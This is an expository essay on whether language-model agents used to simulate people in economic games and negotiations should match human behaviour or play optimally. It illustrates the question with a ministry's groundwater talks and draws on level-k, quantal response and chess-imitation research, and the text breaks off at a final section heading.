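# Simulating boundedly rational people with language models: resemblance to human behaviour and strategic optimality as separate objectives

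## Equilibrium play, human play and how language models are trained

Researchers simulate people with language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by having a model play a person in an economic game, a negotiation or a policy exercise. Social scientists often use this method because running a model costs less than a pool of volunteers, as Teo notes in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026). Judging such a simulation requires some game theory, which works out what perfectly calculating players would do, some knowledge of what people do instead, and a rough idea of how developers train the models.

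Suppose a ministry plans to cap the groundwater farms may pump, and its staff want to rehearse what they expect to be hard talks with a farmers' union, a city water utility and a conservation group. They have a language model play each party, run the talks two hundred times and count how many runs end in a compromise. To interpret that count, they must first decide how the simulated union should behave. It could use whatever strategy wins its members the most water, or it could act as the real union would, with leaders who cannot work out every consequence of a clause and who may walk out over an offer they find insulting. These are separate objectives, and they can give very different counts. The ministry needs the strong player to learn where a clever opponent could exploit its draft plan, and the lifelike one to learn how the talks are likely to go.

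### Best responses, equilibrium and the limits of calculation

A best response is the action that earns a player the most, given what that player expects the others to do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, split this idea into two assumptions: each player responds best to their beliefs, and those beliefs match what the others actually do. The second assumption is more demanding. Someone can reason faultlessly from mistaken beliefs about their opponents and still end up far from equilibrium.

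Herbert Simon had already criticized the assumption that players calculate their best choice, on other grounds, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). The theory requires a person to list every possible outcome, rank them all consistently and, in most versions, assign them probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or can, when a choice is complex. He used chess as an example. From the middle of a game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each side. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, Simon reduced the number of lines worth examining to fewer than a hundred.

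His other example, the sale of a house, is closer to bargaining. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller could in principle compute the ideal acceptance price for each day, but only by knowing how likely every offer is on every later day. Simon's seller uses a cruder method, starting with a high price in mind, adjusting it up or down as offers come in, and selling to the first buyer who meets it. Simon called this price the aspiration level. It rises when satisfactory offers are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

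Economists now call this way of choosing satisficing, which means accepting the first option that meets an aspiration. Simon also introduced "bounded rationality", the wider term for decision-making under limits of time, information and computation, but only later, in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. The same entry describes a disagreement about what the term implies. Many economists treat a boundedly rational person as an optimiser who also takes into account the time and effort that thinking takes, whereas Simon wanted to describe the procedure people follow, including its rules for searching and stopping. This difference matters for simulation because two procedures may produce the same average settlement while one leads to deadlock far more often.

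### The beauty contest and steps of reasoning

The beauty contest game shows the gap between equilibrium and human play clearly. Everyone in a group writes down a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers guess which faces other readers will find prettiest.

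The average cannot exceed 100, so no guess above 67 does better than 67. If everyone sees this, nobody guesses above 67, so no guess above about 44 makes sense. The ceiling then drops to 30, to 20, and on down to 0. The only equilibrium is for every player to guess 0. At any other set of guesses, whoever guessed highest could improve their chance of winning by guessing lower.

Rosemarie Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people play for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks, about $13. In the version where the target was two-thirds of the average guess, the 67 players' first-round guesses averaged 36.73, and nobody guessed 0, the equilibrium. Two-thirds of that average is about 24.5, so a player who guessed 0 would have lost to anyone who guessed 25. "Playing well" could therefore mean choosing the equilibrium or choosing the best response to the other players, 25,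 but neither number is a good description of how people played.

Their guesses did follow a pattern. Nagel took 50 as a natural starting point, since it is the average if everyone guesses at random. A player who expects random guesses should guess two-thirds of 50, or 33. A player who expects the others to guess 33 should guess 22, and a third step gives 15. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22, with few in between, and at most a tenth reflected three steps or more. When Nagel changed the fraction to one-half, the clusters moved to match, which is good evidence that people were multiplying down from 50 rather than choosing favourite numbers.

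In level-k models, a level-0 player does not think strategically, and a player at each higher level best-responds to the level below. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) surveys these models and concludes that people's first responses to a game often depart systematically from equilibrium, and that level-k models often predict those responses better than equilibrium does.

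The limit to first responses matters because play changes with repetition. Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw the results after each, and by the last round the average guess in the two-thirds sessions had fallen to between 3 and 17. The data do not support the idea that players learned to think more steps ahead, because the most common depth, measured from the previous round's average, stayed at two steps throughout. Most players seem to have used a simpler method. They compared their last guess with the number that would have won and shifted in that direction; on average, 73 percent of the adjustments fit this rule. People can therefore move towards an equilibrium without working it out, so a simulation of a single negotiation has different human behaviour to match than a simulation of the tenth meeting between the same parties.

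Camerer and his co-authors changed one assumption of the level-k model. A level-2 player in that model believes that everyone else is at level 1, which is a strange belief about a mixed group. In their cognitive hierarchy model, a player who takes k steps of reasoning expects a mixture of all the lower types, in the right relative proportions, and overlooks only the possibility that others take as many steps or more. The proportions follow a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ)τ^k/k!, where τ is the average number of steps. The table shows the two-thirds game under both models, with τ at 1.5.

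| Steps of reasoning | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess | Share of players at τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 (average) | 50 (average) | 22% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 25% |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 13% |

The models' predictions start to differ with the two-step player. This player expects 40 percent of the lower types to guess at random and 60 percent to guess 33.3. The expected average is therefore 40, and the player guesses two-thirds of that, or 26.7. Each further step changes the guess by less.

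An average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fits a wide range of games, but Camerer and colleagues found large differences between groups of people. They estimated 1.1 steps for Nagel's students, 1.0 for a group of company chief executives, whose average guess was 37.9, and 3.7 for game theorists, whose average guess was 19.1. People also seemed to use more steps when the stakes were higher. So there is no single human depth of reasoning for a simulation to copy, and the ministry would need to find out how deeply this union and this utility think about this subject.

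People sometimes play close to equilibrium. In market entry experiments, players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. The number who enter is very close to the number the market can hold, even on the first try and without communication. The cognitive hierarchy model can also explain this result, because players who reason two steps enter when they expect those who reason fewer steps to leave room, and stay out when they expect a crowd. Still, too many players enter small markets and too few enter large ones.

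### Noisy choice

Apart from those at level 0, the players in these models never slip. Each computes a best response and takes it every time. Real people make mistakes, and they make cheap ones more often than expensive ones. Quantal response is the name for choice of this sort. In its usual form, the logit, the probability of taking action a is

P(a) = exp(λ × expected payoff of a) / Σ exp(λ × expected payoff of b),

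where the sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions b, and λ measures how sharply the player responds to payoffs.

Suppose a player chooses between action A, with an expected payoff of €3, and action B, with an expected payoff of €2. With λ = 0 the player ignores payoffs and picks each action half the time. With λ = 1 the player picks A about 73 percent of the time, and with λ = 5 more than 99 percent. As λ goes to infinity the player always picks A, which is the best response. The player also picks B less often when doing so loses more money. If B's expected payoff is zero, a player with λ = 1 picks A 95 percent of the time.

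So far this describes one person choosing alone. In a game, the expected payoffs depend on what others do, and the others make mistakes too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, therefore required each player's beliefs to match the noisy choices that result from those beliefs. For example, two firms might each decide whether to enter a market. A firm earns 3 if it enters alone, 0 if both enter and 1 if it stays out. If the rival enters with probability p, entering yields 3(1 − p) on average, which is 2 − 3p more than staying out. If each firm believes that p is 0.5 and λ = 1, the formula has each enter 62 percent of the time, so the belief is too low. A belief of 62 percent leads to entry 53 percent of the time, so that belief is too high. Belief and behaviour agree only at about 57 percent, which is the quantal response equilibrium. As λ grows,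 this figure rises towards two-thirds, the Nash equilibrium in which both firms enter with the same probability.

In equilibrium, players hold correct beliefs about how others will play and best respond to those beliefs. The cognitive hierarchy relaxes only the first requirement, and quantal response equilibrium relaxes only the second.

One fair objection to quantal response equilibrium is that noise can explain anything. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that the general form of the theory can fit any pattern of behaviour in any standard one-shot game. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, accept the proof but reply that it depends on allowing the errors for different actions to have different distributions or to depend on one another. If the errors are independent and identically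 distributed, as nearly every application assumes, people must choose the better of two actions more often, and data can contradict that prediction. The reply seems right to me, but only in the limited sense that a good fit is informative when the assumptions about noise are fixed in advance.

Short-sightedness and noise can also occur in the same person. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied more than a thousand people on 121 board games related to noughts and crosses, which almost none of them had seen before. Its model of a novice looks one move ahead and scores each move by how far it advances the player's own goal and blocks the opponent's. It then chooses a move at random, with probabilities set by a rule of the same form as the logit. When 238 people estimated how fair each game would be before playing it, simulated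 play by this novice accounted for 81 percent of the variation in their answers. A stronger player that searched about five moves deep accounted for 65 percent, and a version of the novice without the noise accounted for 53 percent. The stronger player was therefore a worse model of people in these games, though board games differ considerably from negotiations.

### Refusing a bad offer

People sometimes depart from textbook play for reasons that have little to do with calculation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who knows this offers the smallest amount possible. As Goeree and colleagues point out, however, every offer is consistent with some Nash equilibrium, because a responder's strategy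 may include a threat to refuse anything lower. Theory predicts the smallest offer only if we rule out threats that the responder would have no reason to carry out.

In ultimatum game experiments, people often refuse offers below roughly 30 percent of the sum, according to Teo's summary. Difficulty following a long chain of reasoning does not explain why someone turns down €2 out of €10, since the choice is between €2 and nothing. Noise does not explain it well either, because the logit formula with money as the payoff cannot produce a refusal rate above one-half for any positive offer.

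The natural explanation is that responders care about how the shares compare. Suppose a responder values a deal at their own share minus α for every euro by which the proposer's share exceeds it. An offer of €2 leaves the proposer €6 ahead and is worth 2 − 6α, so the responder refuses whenever α is greater than one-third. An offer of €4 leaves a gap of only €2, so the responder accepts it unless α is greater than 2. Given those preferences, refusing the low offer is a best response. The farmers' union might likewise reject a cap that leaves its members better off than no agreement, because the city gives up so much less. A simulation that reproduced only people's limited depth of reasoning would leave out this concern and would probably predict too many compromises.

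### From a text predictor to a simulated negotiator

Developers train a language model in stages that have different aims. In pretraining, the model receives an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Predictions score best when they match the frequencies in the text. If three in ten passages of a certain kind continue with a refusal and seven with an acceptance, the ideal prediction gives refusal a probability of 30 percent and acceptance 70 percent. A base model, which has had only this training, in that sense imitates human writing, including its variety. But writing is an imperfect record of behaviour. The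 text includes textbooks that solve the beauty contest as well as reports of how people play it, and it contains far more accounts of negotiations than transcripts of them.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers typically show it examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from human ratings or, for mathematics and programming, from automatic checks. The aim is now to produce answers that score well, which can include uncommon ones. In reasoning mode, a model writes out private deliberation before it answers, and each line can build on the ones before it. A few such lines are enough to follow the beauty contest's ceiling from 67 down to 0. Researchers have directly tested whether these later stages make models less like people.

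When a language model produces text, it gives each candidate token a score z, and the program draws a token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the sampling temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 80 and 20 percent at T = 1, they have 94 and 6 percent at T = 0.5, and 67 and 33 percent at T = 2. The formula is the quantal response formula with 1/T in place of λ, but temperature is a doubtful way to simulate human error because z measures how well a token continues the text, not the payoff in the game. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more frequent, however much they cost the player. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) adds that temperature may widen the spread around one level of reasoning, while the spread in human play comes largely from people who reason at different levels.

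A researcher turns a model into an agent by writing a prompt that describes a role, its interests and the rules, and adding a record of what has happened so far. The model's reply becomes the agent's move. A program adds that move to the record, shows the other agents any part of it they are allowed to see, and requests the next reply. The model's parameters usually stay fixed during a run, so an agent can react to earlier rounds only through the record in its prompt.

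Simulating people with language models is a form of agent-based simulation, an older method that derives social outcomes from the interaction of many simulated individuals. Traditionally, the researcher writes a rule for each individual by hand, such as Simon's rule of accepting the first offer above an aspiration level. With a language model, the researcher describes a person and the model determines how that person behaves. This lets agents argue in ordinary language but makes their behaviour harder to inspect.

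The results of a simulation depend a good deal on its settings. For one of the games in the study of level-k players, Teo put simulated people in groups of four for ten rounds. Each received twenty tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pot, which returned 0.4 of every token to each member. Six model sizes, five temperatures, two levels of numerical precision, base or post-trained versions and three wordings of the prompt gave 360 ways to run nominally the same experiment. The ministry's staff would face similar choices before the first simulated meeting, and they could not use game theory to work out which combination of settings would produce behaviour most like that of a farmers' union.

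## The view that resembling people and playing well are separate objectives

Andric (2026) argues in *When Reasoning Models Hurt Behavioral Simulation* that "model capability and simulation fidelity are different objectives", so the most capable model available may not be the best stand-in for a ministry to use in its rehearsal. Andric distinguishes a solver, a model used to find the best move, from a sampler, a model used to draw behaviour from the range that people would plausibly show. A good solver plays consistently and efficiently, while a good sampler must let its agents concede late, misjudge their leverage, settle for a mediocre deal or fail to agree. Andric does not hold that reasoning is harmful in general, and a model that imitates a union badly might still advise one well.

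Let q(a) be the probability that the simulated player takes action a, u(a) the average payoff of that action against the other players, and p(a) the share of people who take it. A solver maximises Σ q(a)u(a). This sum is a weighted average of the payoffs, so no mixture of actions can beat taking the best single action every time. Varying its play helps a solver only if an opponent could otherwise learn the pattern and exploit it. A sampler minimises a distance between p and q, which reaches zero only when the two agree on every action, so it must make bad choices as often as people do.

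### Measuring the distance from people

Suppose 30 percent of people refuse an offer of €2 out of €10, and simulated players refuse it 10 percent of the time. The total variation distance is

TV = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

which here is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of simulated choices that someone would have to change to make the two distributions match.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/q(a)], compares the probabilities by their ratio instead of their difference. In the example it is 0.15. Log loss, −Σ p(a) ln q(a), measures how improbable people's actual choices are under the simulation, and here it is 0.76. It equals the divergence plus a constant that reflects how varied the human choices are, so even a perfect simulation would have a log loss of 0.61 here. Developers also minimise log loss in pretraining, with tokens in place of actions.

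These measures differ greatly in how much they penalize a simulation for omitting something people do. If the simulated players never refused, the total variation distance would rise only to 0.3, but the divergence and the log loss would both be infinite, because the simulation would give refusal a probability of zero.

### The 11–20 game

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) presents a game that makes the conflict between the two objectives easy to compute. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 shekels. Asking for 20 is the obvious starting point. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The bonus does not reduce the other player's payoff, so fairness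 matters less than in the ultimatum game.

No single request is an equilibrium, because the other player would want to undercut it or, if it were 11, to ask for 20. In the symmetric equilibrium, players randomize so that every request they use earns 20 shekels on average. A request for 19 earns 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so that chance must be 5 percent. The same calculation for lower requests gives 10 percent for 19, 15 for 18, 20 for 17 and 25 for 16, which leaves 25 percent for 15.

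Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. The last column of the table shows what each request would earn on average against these students.

| Request | Students | Equilibrium | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 5% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 12% | 10% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 30% | 15% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 32% | 20% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 6% | 25% | 22.4 |
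| 15 | 1% | 25% | 16.2 |
| 14 | 6% | 0 | 14.2 |
| 13 | 3% | 0 | 14.2 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 12.6 |
| 11 | 4% | 0 | 11.0 |

About three-quarters of the students asked for 19, 18 or 17, which correspond to one, two and three steps of reasoning. When unexpectedly asked to explain their choice afterwards, almost all of those who chose 18 or 19, and 77 percent of those who chose 17, described this kind of reasoning. Many of those who asked for 16 or less said they had guessed. *Noisy Introspection in the 11–20 Game* (Goeree, Louis and Zhang, 2018) replicated the pattern.

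The best response to these students is to ask for 17 every time. The next table compares that strategy with some others.

| Strategy | Average earnings | Total variation distance | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The students themselves | 20.3 | 0 | 1.77 |
| Always 17 | 23.0 | 0.68 | infinite |
| Equilibrium mix | 20.3 | 0.43 | infinite |
| Each request equally often | 17.4 | 0.44 | 2.30 |
| Always 20 | 20.0 | 0.94 | infinite |

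Always asking for 17 earns more than the equilibrium mix or uniform random play, but it resembles the students' choices less than either. Higher earnings do not always go with less resemblance, since always asking for 20 earns less than always asking for 17 and resembles the students' choices even less. The equilibrium mix earns almost exactly what the students earn against one another, yet 43 percent of its choices would have to change to match theirs. A simulation can therefore reproduce people's average earnings without closely reproducing their behaviour.

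Simulated players can vary in their behaviour without resembling people. Players who choose at random vary more than the students did, but unlike the students, they ask for 12 as often as for 17. Researchers who check only for variety would rate random play highest.

The choice of measure also affects the ranking. The equilibrium mix and random play are about equally far from the students in total variation, but the mix has infinite log loss because it gives zero probability to requests of 14 or less, which 13 percent of the students made. Taking a tenth of the mix's probability and spreading it evenly over all ten requests cuts its log loss to 2.26, slightly better than random play. Exchanging p and q in the divergence makes the result for random play infinite, because no student asked for 12, while the result for always asking for 17 is only 1.14. Researchers should therefore decide in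 advance whether it is worse for a simulation to omit things people do or to include things they never do.

### Four levels of match

So far each player has made only one choice, but a negotiation involves many. A simulation can match people at four levels. The first is the individual's choice, which is what a particular person does in a particular situation, such as whether this union's leader accepts this clause. The second is the distribution of choices, which is how often each action occurs across a population, as in the 11–20 game. The third is the course of an interaction, including who concedes first, how much, and after how many refusals. The fourth, which the ministry wants to count, is the distribution of outcomes, or how often repeated runs end in each possible way.

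A match in the overall distribution can hide failures in individual choices. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had models play a matching game with two actions, where the equilibrium is to choose each half the time. In reasoning mode, one model, Gemma 4, picked whichever action was listed first in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, the model still chose each action half the time overall. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes how errors about shoppers who buy and errors about shoppers who do not can cancel, so that the simulated population looks realistic on average. The same could happen in the ministry's talks if the simulated union gave way too easily and the simulated utility never gave way.

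A simulation can also match the distribution of people's choices but predict the wrong outcomes. Suppose that 70 percent of real unions accept a certain offer at the first meeting and 30 percent refuse it, and that the ministry can repeat the offer twice more. If every simulated union has a 70 percent chance of accepting each time, fewer than 3 percent of the talks end without agreement. If instead 30 percent of the simulated unions refuse every time and the rest accept, 30 percent of the talks end without agreement. Both simulations match the real unions' choices at the first meeting, but only the first simulation gives the ministry a reason to repeat the offer.

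Running one model many times tends to produce the first kind of simulation. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret words such as "only" and "even", argues that variation between runs is noise around one fixed judgement, whereas people differ in the judgement itself. Simulated interactions can also look lifelike but have the wrong outcome. In Andric's experiment, one model's agents softened their positions in most runs but never reached agreement.

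### Temperature and human error

Raising the sampling temperature can make simulated players less uniform, but it does so without regard to how much each mistake costs. Suppose a model asks for 17 in 98 percent of runs and for 16 and 11 in 1 percent each. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would increase the shares of 16 and 11 to about 8 percent each. Against Arad and Rubinstein's students, asking for 16 instead of 17 costs 0.6 shekels, while asking for 11 costs 12. A player who followed the quantal response formula with λ = 0.5 would ask for 16 about 300 times as often as 11.

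A higher temperature can still bring a simulation closer to people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that raising the temperature narrowed the gap in a stock-ordering experiment, where the model's answers, unlike people's, had clustered on a few options. The 11–20 game shows how this can happen with a model that asks for 17 almost every time and gives the nine other requests equal, tiny probabilities. As the temperature rises, the model's distance from the students falls from 0.68 to 0.27, then climbs towards 0.44 as its play becomes uniform. At the closest point, it asks for 17 as often as the students do, 32 percent of the time, but it asks for 18 only 8 percent of the time, compared with their 30 percent. Its mistakes also lower its earnings to 18.8 shekels, below the students' 20.3.

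Payoff-sensitive noise roughly reproduces how much mistakes reduce earnings, but it brings the simulated choices no closer to the students' choices. A player who responds to the students' actual choices by the quantal response formula, with λ = 0.3, earns 21.0, and its choices are at a distance of 0.28 from theirs. This player also asks for 18 much less often than the students do. Most of the students who chose 18 believed that others would ask for 19. Adding noise to the best response to the students' actual choices cannot reproduce such a widely shared mistaken belief.

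A mix of reasoning levels fits the students' choices much better. Arad and Rubinstein fitted a model in which about a third of choices are random and the rest come from players taking zero to three steps of reasoning. Its predictions are 0.07 from the students' choices. They estimated the model's proportions from those same choices, so some of this closeness is guaranteed, and a new group would be a harder test. Goeree, Louis and Zhang tested several models on variants of the game, and the best predictions came from models in which players make errors and everyone knows it.

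In most experiments with language models, adjusting the temperature has been of limited use. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) reported approximately the same results in the 11–20 game at temperatures of 0.5 and 1. In a word association task, *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found that higher temperatures made the models' answers more varied, though still less varied than those of 100 human participants, and generally less typical of people. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tested games in which players do well by choosing differently from one another, and people still outperformed the models at the highest temperature each model allowed. Foster found that higher temperatures pushed choice probabilities towards one half whatever the payoffs. One half is the equilibrium for one role in the matching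 game, so extra randomness would look like better play in that role and worse play in the other.

### The precedent in chess

Computer chess researchers separated the two objectives before anyone simulated negotiations with language models. Chess programs had long been stronger than any human player, so in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tried to predict the move a human would play rather than find the best one. They tested programs on games from the website Lichess, at nine levels of skill.

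Chess sites usually make a strong program beatable by limiting how far ahead it searches, a simple way of imposing bounded rationality, but this does not make it play like a person. Fifteen such versions of Stockfish, then the champion program, predicted between 33 and 41 percent of human moves. Every version predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, including those meant to play at a weak player's level. Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself, predicted at most 46 percent of human moves.

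McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained Leela's type of neural network on human games, using 12 million for each skill level. The resulting models, called Maia, predicted up to 53 percent of moves, and each did best on players close to the level it was trained on. They were also better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes. Searching ahead, which is essential to strong play, made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points worse. However, a later method that combines search with imitation has done slightly better than imitation alone.

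*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current version, Maia-3, predicts 57.1 percent of moves. The same network design also made Leela more than 100 points stronger on the Elo rating scale, enough to win tournaments against Stockfish. So the two objectives do not require different kinds of network. The difference came from the training, since Maia-3 learned from moves people had played and Leela learned from games against itself.

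A good imitator may also need information that a solver can mostly ignore. Maia-3 was trained without moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that takes time into account and outperforms Maia-3 by 1.3 percentage points overall and by 4.9 when players are nearly out of time. Scrambling the time information removed most of the 4.9-point gain, so training on hurried moves does not explain it alone. In a negotiation, the equivalent information might be a deadline or how long the union's leaders have been in the room.

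Predicting moves tests the individual's choice, however, and a sampler can do badly on it. In the 11–20 game, a program that always guesses 17 is right for 32 percent of the students. A perfect sampler, which draws its guesses from the students' own distribution, is right only 22 percent of the time. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that even the same chess player will not always repeat a move in the same position, which keeps the highest possible accuracy far below 100 percent. It therefore also reports perplexity, the exponential of log loss, which rewards correct probabilities. The chess research is good evidence that weakening a solver does not make it play like a person, but much weaker evidence that anyone can build a faithful union, because no archive exists of millions of groundwater negotiations sorted by the negotiators' skill.

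### When the objectives coincide

The total variation distance between people and a solver that always takes the best action is 1 minus the share of people who take that action. If 95 percent of people accept an even split, a solver that always accepts is 0.05 away from them, so playing optimally hardly reduces its resemblance to people. In chess, every program predicted people better in positions with only one good move. People try to win, which explains both this result and why the strongest versions of Stockfish predicted even weak players slightly better than most weakened versions did.

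Teo turns this into a practical test. Anyone using a model as a stand-in for people should first check how far people depart from the strategic solution in that setting. If the departure is small, a model that fails to resemble people probably lacks skill, and a more capable model or a better prompt may fix this. If it is large, even a model that finds the solution perfectly can be a poor stand-in, and more skill will not help.

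How far a model must depart from equilibrium to resemble people also depends on which people it stands for. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, raised one player's prize for one of the two actions in a matching game. In equilibrium, that player would still choose each action half the time, but 96 percent of participants in that role chose the one with the large prize. In Foster's version of the game, six models in reasoning mode chose it in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies, so they resembled these people by departing from equilibrium. In *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China*, participants played much closer to equilibrium, so the same models would presumably be worse stand-ins for them.

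Small departures also add up over a long interaction. If a solver differs from people in 5 percent of choices, independently each time, about 64 percent of twenty-move negotiations will contain at least one move that a person would have made differently. One such move, such as a refusal where a person would have accepted, may be enough to change the outcome.

Stronger models need not be worse samplers, because predicting how people will answer is itself a problem that a knowledgeable model can solve. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 sets of human data, from moral dilemmas to economic choices. It scored each model by total variation distance, with 100 for a perfect match and 0 for doing no better than uniform guessing. On a simple version of that scale, the equilibrium mix in the 11–20 game scores about 2 and always asking for 17 scores about −55. The best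 model scored 40.8, and across models the scores had a correlation of 0.94 with results on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning.

But Hu and colleagues asked the assistant models to state what percentage of people would give each answer, not to play one of those people. Foster tested whether models can act on such percentages by telling six of them to choose between two letters with given probabilities. None did so reliably without a tool for generating random numbers. When the probabilities were unequal, two of the three commercial models chose the more likely letter every time, and the third did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. A model may therefore correctly estimate that 30 percent of unions would refuse an offer and still accept in every run when it plays the union.

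## The view that capable models can already stand in for people

Many social scientists expect a capable model to play a person well because it has learned to predict what people write. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) make this argument at length in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. They call a language model *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the perfectly calculating person of economic theory, and suggest that economists use it in the same way, by giving it preferences, information and a situation and seeing what it does.

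Language models are trained on text in which people haggle, weigh job offers, complain about prices and explain what they bought, and on most published social science. A model can hardly predict such text well without learning regularities in how people choose, including their mistakes. Because pretraining rewards accurate probabilities, the model should also learn how much those choices vary. A prompt that describes a role and a situation should therefore draw out the habits of people who fit the description. More capable models should do this better, since in reasoning mode they can work out how someone with certain traits would respond. SimBench scores rise with general capability, which fits this expectation.

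Economists usually trust what people do over what they say, and a language model learns only from what people say. Horton and colleagues reply that people also write about their purchases and their private reasoning. For example, one author's parent, who runs a construction company, finds it useful to read upside down because other negotiators often write the price they would settle for on the paper in front of them. This story is now online, so models can learn from it. However, such text about negotiations is probably scarce.

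### The founding studies

In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, the backgrounds of real respondents to American election surveys and asked how each would vote. The simulated votes came close to the real ones, both overall and within many subgroups. The researchers also asked people to tell GPT-3's writing about politics from human writing. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers treat people's failure to tell the two apart as evidence that a simulation is valid. This is weak evidence for a simulated negotiation, because a model can sound human while making decisions that don't seem human.

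Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) used models to simulate whole samples of participants in four classic studies, and called these simulations Turing experiments. The models reproduced the general pattern of human results in the ultimatum game, a test of confusing sentences and Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. In the fourth study, which involved estimating general-knowledge quantities, some of the newer models were far more accurate than people are, an early sign that a more capable model can be a worse imitation.

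The first draft of Horton's paper also used GPT-3, but the current version, from February 2026, repeats and extends the experiments with newer models. In one of the original surveys, about 82 percent of people thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. GPT-4, answering as people of six political leanings, judged larger increases more harshly and was most critical when answering as left-leaning people. In another experiment, five models divided a road-safety budget, and all favoured whichever split the question presented as the current one, as people do.

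A third experiment bears directly on bounded rationality. Participants put a value on a set of 100 boxes, some of which contain money. In one version they receive the contents of a random box, and in the other they receive the average of all the boxes, which involves no risk and takes only simple arithmetic to value correctly. People make the same errors in both versions, valuing the set too highly when few boxes contain money and too little when most do. The three more capable models that Horton and his co-authors tested mostly gave the correct average, but when told "you are very bad at math" they made errors like people's. These models had evidently learned something about how people make mistakes, but they did not show it when given a neutral prompt.

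The largest early comparison in games, by Mei and colleagues (2024), covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 88,595 people who had played on MobLab, an online platform for economics experiments. According to Teo, the chatbots' choices were on average "statistically indistinguishable from a random human", though more generous and cooperative. Hullman and colleagues describe the method as repeatedly drawing one choice by a chatbot and one by a person, then checking which is more common among people.

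This test rewards typical choices, so a player that always makes the same choice can pass it. In the 11–20 game, a program that always asks for 17 would win 68 percent of comparisons with Arad and Rubinstein's students and tie the rest, although it poorly matches the distribution of their choices.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Later studies covered many more experiments. Cui and colleagues (2025) simulated 156 studies from psychology and management, and Hullman and colleagues report that the models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. But up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant among people were significant in the simulations. A method that finds effects nearly everywhere will find most of the real ones, so the 81 percent is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. *The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4's success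 rate was 76 percent for main effects and only 47 percent for interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

Better evidence comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, first circulated in 2024. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples. They had GPT-4 estimate how people of various backgrounds would answer after seeing the material shown to each experimental group, and used the difference between the groups' average simulated answers as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results, and they were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

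The published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), adds that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to the economist Steve Bickley. Correlation does not reflect this error. If the real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the predictions are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is still 1. The ministry might therefore use such a model to rank three drafts of its cap by their appeal to farmers, but the model's estimate of how many farmers a better draft would win over would be unreliable. The correlations were also lower in 15 megastudies, which each compare many interventions, although pooled expert forecasts did no better on those studies.

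### Simulating a thousand particular people

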